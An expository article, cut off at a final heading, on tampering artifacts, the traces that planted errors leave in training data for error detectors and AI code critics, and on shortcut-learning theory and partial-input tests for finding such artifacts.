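# Tampering artifacts: when error detectors learn the traces of planted errors

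## How a planted error can give itself away

A tampering artifact is a feature that someone leaves in a piece of work while deliberately putting a mistake into it. It reveals the tampering but is not the mistake itself. Such artifacts are a problem for people who build error detectors, the machine-learning models that judge whether, or where, a text or program contains an error. Some error detectors, called critics, read a task and an answer and write down what is wrong with the answer. OpenAI runs one as an automatic reviewer on every code change its engineers propose, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

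Error detectors very often learn from planted errors, which a person, program or model has inserted on purpose. The alternative is to use natural errors, such as those a model makes while trying to answer correctly or the ordinary bugs people write by accident. A detector trained on planted errors may learn to find mistakes, but it may also learn to find traces left by the planting, and its test scores can look much the same either way.

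### Why researchers plant errors

There are too few reliably labeled natural errors to train a detector on. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, searched the histories of open-source Python projects for bugs in which the programmer had used the wrong variable, and found 1,309. They created another 147,409 by injecting the same kind of bug into correct functions.

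Labelling real errors reliably is harder than finding enough of them. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a group of datasets of correct and flawed solutions, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions and assess a model's answer to it. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician reached the official answer, and since it was unclear whether the clinicians or the answer key were wrong, Recchia and colleagues flagged those questions as unreliable. They had picked mostly questions that a strong model got wrong, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. Errors in scientific papers are also hard to label. Retraction notes often fail to name the exact error, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS*, and one earlier team that relied on human annotation collected 91 errors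 from 83 papers. Xi and colleagues had language models insert errors instead, which gave them 713 papers with one known error each.

Whoever plants an error knows where it is and can describe it. This information helps even when people are the judges. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, found that two raters often disagree about which of two critiques is better, but agree noticeably more when they have a description of a known bug.

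### From a correct answer to a trained detector

The procedure starts with an output that is probably correct. Xi and colleagues used papers accepted by a major machine-learning conference, because a model that found a genuine mistake in a weaker paper would be marked down for it. A tamperer then plants an error. The tamperer can be a simple program, like the one He and colleagues used to pick a bug at random from all the possible ones, or a contractor editing code by hand, as at OpenAI. Increasingly, it is a language model. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) have a model first plan a flaw in the design of a machine-learning experiment, then edit the text to introduce it. The median design is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text.

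The next step is to check that the change did break something. For code, this can take little effort. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, keep a change only if at least one of the project's tests now fails. Prose has no such tests, so Ebadian and colleagues put their items through a series of model-run checks and had people with graduate training review a sample. From that sample, they estimate that 86% of the items contain a real and consequential flaw.

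The tamperer's record of the change now serves as the answer key. A plain classifier is trained to label outputs as tampered or untouched. A critic instead writes several critiques of the same tampered answer, and raters compare them. A second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that this second model scores highly. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the person who had inserted the bug also compared the critiques, and so could easily tell which ones had caught it. Testing then usually follows the same method, with new outputs but the same sort of tamperer.

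At no point does this loop check how the detector reached its verdict.

### One bug in four versions

Suppose the task is to return the largest sum of k consecutive numbers in a list, where k is at least 1 and no larger than the length of the list. This function is correct:

```python
def best_window(values, k):
    total = 0
    for i in range(k):
        total += values[i]
    best = total
    n = len(values)
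    for i in range(k, n):
        total += values[i] - values[i - k]
        best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

The opening loop adds up the first k values. The last loop slides the window along one place at a time, adding the value that enters and subtracting the one that leaves. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and k = 2, the function returns 7. Now let the last loop stop one step early, at `n - 1`. The function never looks at the final window and returns 5. To see that this is wrong, a detector has to work out which windows the loop visits and compare them with what the task asks for. Each version below offers a cheaper way to the same verdict. (Only the second half of the function changes.)

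In this one the tamperer's style breaks with the rest:

```python
    n = len(values)
    for idx in range(k,n-1):
        total=total+values[idx]-values[idx-k]
        if total>best: best=total
    return best
```

The code has spaces around its operators and a counter called `i` until the planted error, where the spaces vanish and the counter becomes `idx`. A detector could do well by flagging every function whose spacing or naming changes partway through, without understanding what `range` does. It would also flag correct code that two colleagues wrote together. Builders of recent datasets know about this risk. The bug-injection prompt in *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, requires an edit that is "localized, realistic, and consistent with the repository style", and Ebadian and colleagues screen their pairs for unnatural prose and remarks about the editing.

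The next version has an edit trace, an artifact that sits at the changed spot:

```python
    n = len(values)
    for i in range(k, len(values) - 1):
        total += values[i] - values[i - k]
        best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

The tamperer wrote out the length again instead of using `n`, which left `n` unused. Any off-the-shelf checker for unused variables would find it. The unused variable also helps a critic, even though a critic has to describe the mistake. It narrows the search to one line, and "off by one" is a good guess about a loop bound.

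Similar traces appear in Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs with their repairs. In *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments*, Prenner and Robbes (2025) report that some comments programmers wrote as part of a repair also appear in the buggy version of the file that the benchmark supplies. One of them, "handle years in era BC", stands where the missing code should go, and its indentation suggests that the repair needs an if-statement. They found 7 such cases among the 26 bugs of one project. Nobody planted these bugs, so real errors can carry such traces too.

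An implausible mistake looks like this:

```python
    for i in range(k, n // 7):
```

No one trying to solve the task would divide the length by seven. The line is wrong because the loop skips windows, but a detector can flag it for the odd 7 without checking the windows at all. Such a detector would also flag correct code that contains an unexplained constant, and would miss a less conspicuous error such as a misplaced `n - 1`.

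Which leaves the quiet one:

```python
    for i in range(k, n - 1):
```

This version shows no sign of tampering when read on its own, but the tamperer may have a habit that shows only across the whole dataset. Suppose the tamperer found early on that shortening the last loop reliably breaks a function, and has done so ever since. A detector can then look only at the last loop and flag any bound that ends in `- 1`. It will wrongly flag some correct functions, because many correct loops need that bound, such as those that compare each value with its right-hand neighbour.

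Language models tend to plant some kinds of bug more than others. When Sonwane and colleagues told a coding agent to introduce bugs, most of them involved either faulty bookkeeping, such as a cache that goes stale, or confusion between copying data and changing it in place. The bugs in SWE-smith, another dataset, built partly with fixed rules, were skewed towards faulty conditions. Bugs that the agent made by accident while trying to add a feature were spread more evenly across types. A tendency towards certain kinds of bug is a weaker pattern than always editing the same line, and Sonwane and colleagues did not test whether a detector could exploit it.

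### Shortcuts

These detectors would be examples of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training and test data but fails where people mean to use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

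They also built a toy case that shows why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the corners. Three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and more pictures from the same source cannot distinguish between them.

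Held-out planted errors come from the same source as the training errors. If every tampered function in the training set has an orphaned variable, so does every tampered function in the test set.

Detectors of security flaws in code have already failed in this way. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested existing detectors, some trained on artificial examples, on code from two large real projects. Performance fell by about 73% on average. One detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) fell from a published 86.9% to 11.12%. Tools for explaining model decisions showed that the detectors relied on features such as particular variable and function names. The drop had other causes too. In some of the older datasets, up to 68% of the examples were duplicates, which inflate test scores even without artifacts. Despite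 all their screening, Ebadian and colleagues warn that models trained on the newer *Tampered ML* may still pick up surface cues from its construction.

### Too easy, or the wrong type

Planted errors can be poor teaching material in two other ways, and people often run all of them together under the word "unrealistic".

A planted error can be too easy. For example, deleting `return best` from a function makes it return nothing. A detector that catches this has read the code and judged it correctly, but it has had no practice on harder errors. A planted error can also be of an unusual type. If every planted bug in a dataset is a wrong loop bound, while the natural errors of the model under review come mostly from misreading the task, a detector could become excellent at checking loop bounds and never learn to compare the code with the request. Injection tools make this more likely because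 they support only a few types of bug, as *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes. *DeepMutants* (2021) warns of both problems when it describes a detector that overfits to "simpler, unrealistic bug types".

In both cases the detector is right about the planted errors for the right reason. A detector that relies on an artifact is right for a reason unrelated to the error, so it also misjudges correct code. This difference can be used to sort the ambiguous cases. The hardest to sort is the tamperer's habit, because a dataset full of shortened loops has both a narrow range of error types and a giveaway. One test is to give the detector a correct function whose last loop properly ends at `n - 1`. The detector will pass the function if it has learned to check loop bounds, but flag it if it has learned the habit.

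The defects can also occur separately. McAleese and colleagues compared the bugs their contractors inserted with natural ones that a rater had already caught. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe, so easiness was evidently not the problem. The critic still learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which is a problem of type. Difficulty is the easiest of the three to adjust. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an agent that plants bugs for another agent to repair and is rewarded most when the repairs rarely succeed but don't always fail. This reward affects difficulty, but it doesn't directly correct a habit of the planting agent that the repairing agent hasn't noticed.

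Comparing errors of the same type can show whether planted errors differ from real ones in other ways. *CLFEC* (2026), a dataset of errors in Chinese professional writing, compares 50 of its errors of each type with 50 of each type from real documents. Two annotators judged whether each error looked natural or artificial. Each annotator called 71.5% of the dataset's errors natural, while they called 89.5% and 79.5% of the real ones natural. The dataset's errors therefore looked less natural even when the types were matched. The measure is rough because the annotators also judged about a tenth and a fifth of the real errors to be artificial, and an error that looks artificial to a person may not contain anything a detector would use.

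A fall in performance on real errors does not show what a detector has learned either. He et al. trained a classifier that was nearly perfect on injected bugs, then replaced the injected bugs in the test with real ones. Recall, the share of bugs it found, dropped by 56%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the two populations of bugs, which is plausible, but a classifier trained only on easy bugs would show the same drop, and so would one that relied on traces of the injection and never checked the code.

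## What theory says about when a detector will use the trace

If every tampered output in the training set contains both an error and a trace, and no clean output contains either, nothing in the data separates the two, just as nothing separated shape from position in the pictures of stars and moons. A detector that looks for errors and one that looks for traces give the same answer on every training example, so they have the same loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

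Researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports stress tests of production-grade systems for images, medical scans, language and health records. Models that had looked equally good performed differently under these tests, rather than all getting worse by the same amount.

Most traces are less reliable than this. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a definition that helps with these. It divides a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. Read strictly, the definition would exclude many tampering artifacts, because a detector that could always tell whether a function is wrong would gain nothing from its spacing. Real detectors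 can't always tell, and a trace is useful to them exactly where they can't. So if dataset builders make planted errors subtler but leave the traces in, the traces become more useful to the detector.

### Why the easier feature tends to come first

Whether a network uses a feature depends only partly on how well the feature predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish this predictivity from availability, which is how easily the model can extract the feature from its input. They generated data with two features, one 64 times stronger in the input than the other. The strong feature indicated the right label 85% of the time and the weak one 90%. Networks relied on the strong feature more than the best possible classifier would have. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced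 it, and extra layers increased it.

In the `best_window` function, a change of spacing is highly available. A loop that stops one step early is less available, because seeing the mistake requires comparing the loop with the task. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a toy task of this sort in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a long row of values, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR function), so neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value is a shortcut that almost always matches the label.

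A small network provably learns the shortcut first. Its sensitivity to the shortcut and to the XOR rule both grow at a compounding rate, but the shortcut has a large head start. Soon the network classifies nearly every example correctly and confidently. Examples it already gets right contribute almost nothing to further updates, so the training signal for the XOR rule fades. After enough training to have learned XOR without a shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions.

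The proof requires exceptions to be very rare. When LaBonte and Muthukumar made them more common in simulations, part of the network eventually learned the XOR rule, while another part kept using the shortcut.

Early in training, a detector can rely more on the trace than on the error itself, even if the trace sometimes disagrees with the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this in a simplified model of training: β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. A trace that agrees with the label 80% of the time meets this condition if it is more than about 1.7 times as strong as the error. Strength and reliability may also reinforce each other, since in experiments in *Shortcut Features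 as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) a shortcut became more available to the model as its correlation with the label rose.

A network that learns a shortcut first can still come to rely more on the core feature. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the class. The networks learned the colour quickly, but the digit itself became dominant later. The researchers attribute this shift to the randomness of updating on small batches of examples, and find that updates computed on the whole dataset at once favour the shortcut. They assume that the network already has separate parts for the two features, and that the core feature is always right while the shortcut sometimes misleads. If a tampering trace never misleads the detector in training, its reliance on the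 trace is not corrected in this way.

All of this theory concerns fairly simple networks trained from scratch. A modern critic starts as a language model that can already read code, so errors may be far more available to it than XOR is to a two-layer network. But a pretrained model can still rely on superficial cues. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to predict which of two answers people prefer. It was right in 91.3% of easy comparisons but only 41.3% of hard ones, where cues such as length and formatting are poor guides.

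Liu and colleagues then tried giving less weight to examples on which the model's preference was sensitive to such cues. When they measured this sensitivity once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%. When they kept measuring it during training, accuracy rose to 50.0%, so the method worked better when it tracked the model's current behavior. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) makes the related point that an artifact is a property of the dataset, which a given model may or may not exploit.

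### A detector with some skill and a useful trace

Suppose a detector has real skill at finding errors but can also use a partly reliable trace, which appears in 70% of tampered outputs and 10% of clean ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags and the share of clean outputs that it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

A detector that flags every output with the trace catches 70% of planted errors and passes 90% of clean outputs, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. If natural errors carry the trace as often as clean text does, the same detector flags 10% of each and scores 50%. Suppose a second detector ignores the trace and checks the work, catching 40% of errors, planted or natural, and flagging 10% of clean outputs. It scores 65% on both kinds of error.

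Finally, suppose that a detector flags an output if either signal is present, and that the signals are independent within each group of outputs. It misses a planted error only if both signals are absent, which happens 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time, so it catches 82%. It passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of clean outputs, so its balanced accuracy on planted errors is 81.5%. It misses 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of natural errors and catches 46%, so its balanced accuracy on natural errors is 63.5%.

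| The detector flags | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy, planted | Balanced accuracy, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trace | 70% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| What its skill finds | 40% | 40% | 10% | 65% | 65% |
| Either | 82% | 46% | 19% | 81.5% | 63.5% |

The combined detector scores best on planted errors but does worse than skill alone on natural ones, where the trace only makes it flag outputs at random. This raises the share of errors caught by 6 points and the false alarm rate by 9, because skill leaves a larger share of clean outputs than of errors unflagged.

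No other way of combining these two signals scores higher on the planted test, so a developer who tunes the detector on that test will arrive at this one. Without the trace, skill raises the score by 15 points over guessing, but it adds only 1.5 points once the detector uses the trace. How much real detectors lose between planted and natural errors has to be measured, but a rising score on planted errors doesn't guarantee a rising score on natural ones.

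### The limit on telling tampered from clean

The 81.5% is an instance of a general limit. A tamper classifier is a model that predicts only whether someone has tampered with an output. Whatever its design, it flags some set A of possible outputs. Write P(A) for the probability that a tampered output falls in that set and Q(A) for the probability that a clean one does. The classifier's balanced accuracy is then

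½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½[P(A) − Q(A)].

The total variation distance between tampered and clean outputs, TV, is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) over all sets A. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore ½ + ½TV. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists the equivalent formula for a classifier's error as "folklore", and *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (Reiser, Schlötterer and Granitzer, 2019) states it for balanced accuracy. (The distance in that paper runs from 0 to 2, so its formula is ½ + ¼TV.) In the invented example, the distance is 0.6 for a classifier given only the trace, 0.3 for one given only the skilled verdict and 0.63 for one given both.

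Many researchers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random tampered output above a random clean one. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives its upper limit as ½ + TV − TV²/2 and applies the formula to detectors of machine-written text. This score can look considerably better than balanced accuracy for the same distance. For example, a distance of 0.3 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 65% but an area of up to 0.755.

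The distance reflects every difference between tampered and clean outputs, including the error itself. If all tampered functions are wrong and all clean ones are right, a perfect code checker would score 100% as a tamper classifier even on a dataset with no artifacts. So a classifier's success does not prove that the dataset has artifacts.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because an actual classifier may perform much worse than the best possible one. Michel and Näf (2020) show in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* that a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance between two distributions. In their toy example, they drew 10,000 points from each of two distributions that differed in 1% of the second one's mass. A classifier with the usual cutoff of 0.5 found no significant difference. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the second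 sample and 13 from the first, which is very unlikely to be chance. Similarly, a detector's accuracy could be almost exactly 50% even if one in a hundred tampered outputs contained a blatant trace.

### When a single feature counts as an artifact

Since the distance counts every difference, someone has to decide which differences are artifacts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a strict view for language understanding, treating any single feature that predicts the label as suspect. Film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, and wouldn't decide from it alone. The paper defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. XOR without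 the added shortcut fits this definition exactly.

Gardner and colleagues model how correlations enter a dataset as selective rejection. Someone draws examples from a balanced source and discards each example that has feature xᵢ and label 0 with probability rᵢ. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − rᵢ). In the invented example, with equal numbers of tampered and clean outputs, 87.5% of the outputs with the trace are tampered. Discarding six out of every seven clean outputs with the trace would give the same share. Collecting more data the same way does not change the 87.5%, but makes it easier to detect. Their test statistic is z = (p̂ − 0.5)/(0.5/√n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of outputs with the feature. A hundred such outputs would give z = 7.5, far beyond what chance would produce.

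They ran this test on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The test flagged many words, including very common ones such as "for" and "to" that correlate only slightly with a label. A model trained on SNLI had learned these correlations. When the input was a single word, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, if the word was among those most strongly correlated with that label than if it was among the least. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

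Their analysis of small edits shows that, under strong independence assumptions, editing a biased dataset removes the bias, for practical purposes, only if the edits change the label about half the time. They also compared two sets of examples that people had edited. In a set of yes/no questions, where the typical rate of label changes was 43%, most of the word correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the correlations were about as strong as before. Planted errors are like the film review edits, because each one is meant to change the label from correct to wrong.

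The main objection to this standard is that it counts nearly every feature as an artifact. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, constructs a tiny grammar for sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Single words in it are uninformative about the label only if reviewers like every food equally and use negation in exactly half of their positive and half of their negative reviews. Real text will almost never meet these conditions. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is necessary for an artifact but not sufficient, and asks instead whether changing the feature would change the label. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with a film usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

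This criterion works quite well on the versions of `best_window`. Renaming `idx` or deleting the unused `n` leaves the function just as wrong, so those are artifacts. Changing `n - 1` to `n` repairs it, so a good detector has to look there. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call such features necessary but not sufficient. In reply to Gardner and colleagues, they argue that a model should depend on such a feature and goes wrong only when it ignores the context, as a detector would if it flagged every loop that ends at `n - 1`. The strange 7 in `n // 7` is harder to classify because it is part of the mistake, and nobody can make it look plausible without planting a different mistake.

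The objection still holds when the data is balanced more thoroughly. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, yet a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of features as well would leave nothing to learn on the XOR task. An error in code is also a combination of features, so a dataset in which no combination predicted the label would be useless for training a detector.

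Eisenstein's criterion seems better for planted errors, and the statistical test can be used to find candidates. Applying the criterion requires knowledge of the subject. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) likewise observe in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that deciding whether a cue is an artifact often depends on expertise and on what one expects the model to do. But a tamperer who keeps good records already has much of that knowledge. The records show which change broke the function, so someone can undo the other changes and rerun the tests.

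### Critics that must name the bug

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT attach its comments to passages quoted from the answer, and raters with a description of the inserted bug judged whether the critique had caught it. A critic therefore gets no credit for just remarking that the spacing looks odd, but a trace can still help it locate the bug, as with the unused `n`.

In a 40-line answer with one wrong line, a critic that comments on four randomly chosen lines hits the wrong one 10% of the time. (CriticGPT highlighted four passages on average.) If a trace narrows the search to five lines, the critic hits the wrong one 80% of the time. Without the trace, it would have to comment on 32 lines to do as well. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch the bug, but longer critiques also contain more invented bugs and nitpicks, which raters count against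 them. A trace lets the critic catch the bug as often as a much longer critique would, without the additional invented bugs and nitpicks.

To name the bug, the critic must also explain what is wrong with the line, which takes some ability to analyze the code and the task. Suppose it does this correctly half the time when it comments on the right line. The 80% chance of finding the right line with the trace then becomes a 40% chance of naming the bug, and the 10% chance without the trace becomes 5%, so the critic with the trace is still eight times as successful. Requiring an explanation defeats a critic that can only detect the trace, but it is much less effective against one that can also analyze some code and uses the trace to choose which lines to examine.

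The more specific an explanation has to be, the more understanding it requires. "Off by one" may be a lucky guess, but a critic has to work through the loop, or run it, to write that `best_window` returns 5 instead of 7 for a particular list. Even a correct explanation doesn't show how the critic found the line, so an audit of explanations would have to establish that separately.

A critic that has relied on traces in this way would fail differently from a classifier that only flags them. It might judge a line well once someone pointed it out, but it lacks practice at searching, and it would have to search for natural errors without traces to help it. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can also be spread over many lines, and that they did not investigate such cases. If a program correctly solves a different problem from the one the user set, there may be no wrong line to find, and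 the critic has to compare the whole program with the request.

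## Tests that hide part of the input

If a detector can't see the request but still flags programs that solve the wrong problem, it must be using something other than a comparison of the program with the request. Researchers call this a partial-input test, because the model has to predict the label without a part of the input that it ought to need. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The tester keeps only a chosen part of every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on the cut training examples and measures its accuracy on the cut test set. Accuracy well above guessing means that the visible part predicts the label, but it doesn't show why.

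### Sentence pairs written by crowd workers

The test became well known through SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it can't be true, and neutral if it might be. Crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. They wrote each hypothesis to fit its label, much as a tamperer edits a program to make it wrong. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to recover the label.

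In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses, with the premises hidden. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

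The classifier could do this because the workers took shortcuts when writing sentences. For entailment they often made the premise more general, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For neutral sentences they added a reason or a detail, so "because", "tall" and "sad" became signs of a neutral label. For contradictions they used "nobody" and "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Sentence length also helped, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

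Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. The example in SNLI's guidelines turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the strongest signs of entailment. A tamperer who is shown one sample bug may likewise plant bugs that resemble it.

Gururangan and colleagues then labeled test items "easy" if their classifier got them right and "hard" if it got them wrong. One of the best models of the time, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy items of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap alone doesn't quite establish this, because the items their classifier got wrong may also be difficult for ordinary reasons.

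Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, split easy items from hard ones more sharply, using short phrases that strongly predicted a label. "Video games", for example, marked a contradiction 85.2% of the time. In the hard items, every such phrase pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a model pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 98.9% on the easy items of SNLI and 75.8% on the hard ones. An older model without that pretraining scored 97.2% and 58.9%. Pretraining narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23, which is still large.

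Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. A classifier given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it reached 69.0% accuracy. One of the six resembles a set of errors planted by a program. Its builders replaced a single word in a sentence, and the label recorded whether the original sentence implied the new one. For example, "That is the way the system works" became "That is the road the system works". Many replacements broke the grammar, and the classifier seems to have used this as a cue. Of 50 sentences it correctly labelled not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 it correctly labelled entailed. The cue was fairly weak overall, raising accuracy from 57.5% to 61.1%.

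In another of the six datasets, a model can succeed on partial input legitimately, by knowing what the words mean. The hypotheses describe properties of the people and things in an event, and anyone who knows the words can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and that "The campaign was sentient" is false. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences. Poliak and colleagues accept that such guessing is a kind of language understanding, though it makes the premise unnecessary.

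### Recognising the writer

Some habits belong to one person, as when a tamperer always shortens the last loop. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for such habits in MultiNLI and in two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A small share of the crowd workers had written most of each dataset.

When Geva and colleagues added the writer's ID to each example, accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. Models could also be trained to identify the writer from the text. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On MultiNLI the scores stayed below 0.5.

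They then trained models without any examples from a chosen group of five writers and tested on that group. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups they tried was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in only about half of the cases.

To check whether the held-out writers had just written harder questions, the researchers held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on both multiple-choice datasets. If the questions had just been harder, accuracy would have stayed low, so the model had evidently lacked exposure to the writer's language. On MultiNLI, which has over 400,000 examples from 380 writers, accuracy changed only marginally.

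Geva and colleagues recommend that no one write both training and test examples. The equivalent for planted errors is to test a detector on errors from tamperers who contributed none to the training set. This takes little effort if the builders record who planted each error. The detector can still learn the habits of the tamperers it trained on, but this won't raise its test score unless the new tamperers share those habits.

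### Sentences written by language models

Language models seem to share writing habits. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. They then trained a hypothesis-only classifier on each writer's sentences and tested it on all the others' sentences, where guessing would be right about a third of the time.

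| Trained on sentences by | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

When classifiers were trained and tested on sentences from the same source, they predicted the label more accurately for language models' sentences than for people's. Testing on a different language model's sentences lowers the score, as expected from Geva and colleagues' remedy, but it stays at 68% or more. Training a detector on one language model's errors and testing it on another's is therefore a weaker check than it appears. The classifier trained on people's sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences than on people's, apparently because GPT-4 used many of the same tricks more regularly.

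The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, out of roughly 45,000. Many of the telltale words came straight from the prompt. None of this made the labels wrong. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself. Checking that every planted error really is an error would likewise fail to reveal that the tamperer keeps planting it in the same way. (All three models are from 2023, so the numbers may be different for newer ones.)

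### Cues that the test misses

If a partial-input model does no better than guessing, it has found no cue in the part it was given, but the full input can still contain an obvious one. Feng and colleagues built two altered versions of SNLI to show this. In the first, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model that reads only the hypotheses can't do better than guessing, while a model that reads both sentences can score 100% by copying the premise.

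Hiding the hypothesis instead would expose that trick. It wouldn't expose the one in their second version, where they put a code word into each sentence and only the combination of the two words determined the label, as in the XOR task.

They also found something similar in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they added one more word to its input, the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. For instance, it now correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when given only the word "camera" from the premise. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people do tend to smile at cameras, but the model is certainly not comparing the two sentences, as the task is meant to require.

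Edit traces in code can also depend on two places in the code. In the version of `best_window` with the unused `n`, a model can detect the trace only if its input includes both the line defining `n` and the loop that no longer uses it. A test that shows the model one line at a time would miss the trace.

### Guessing the hidden part

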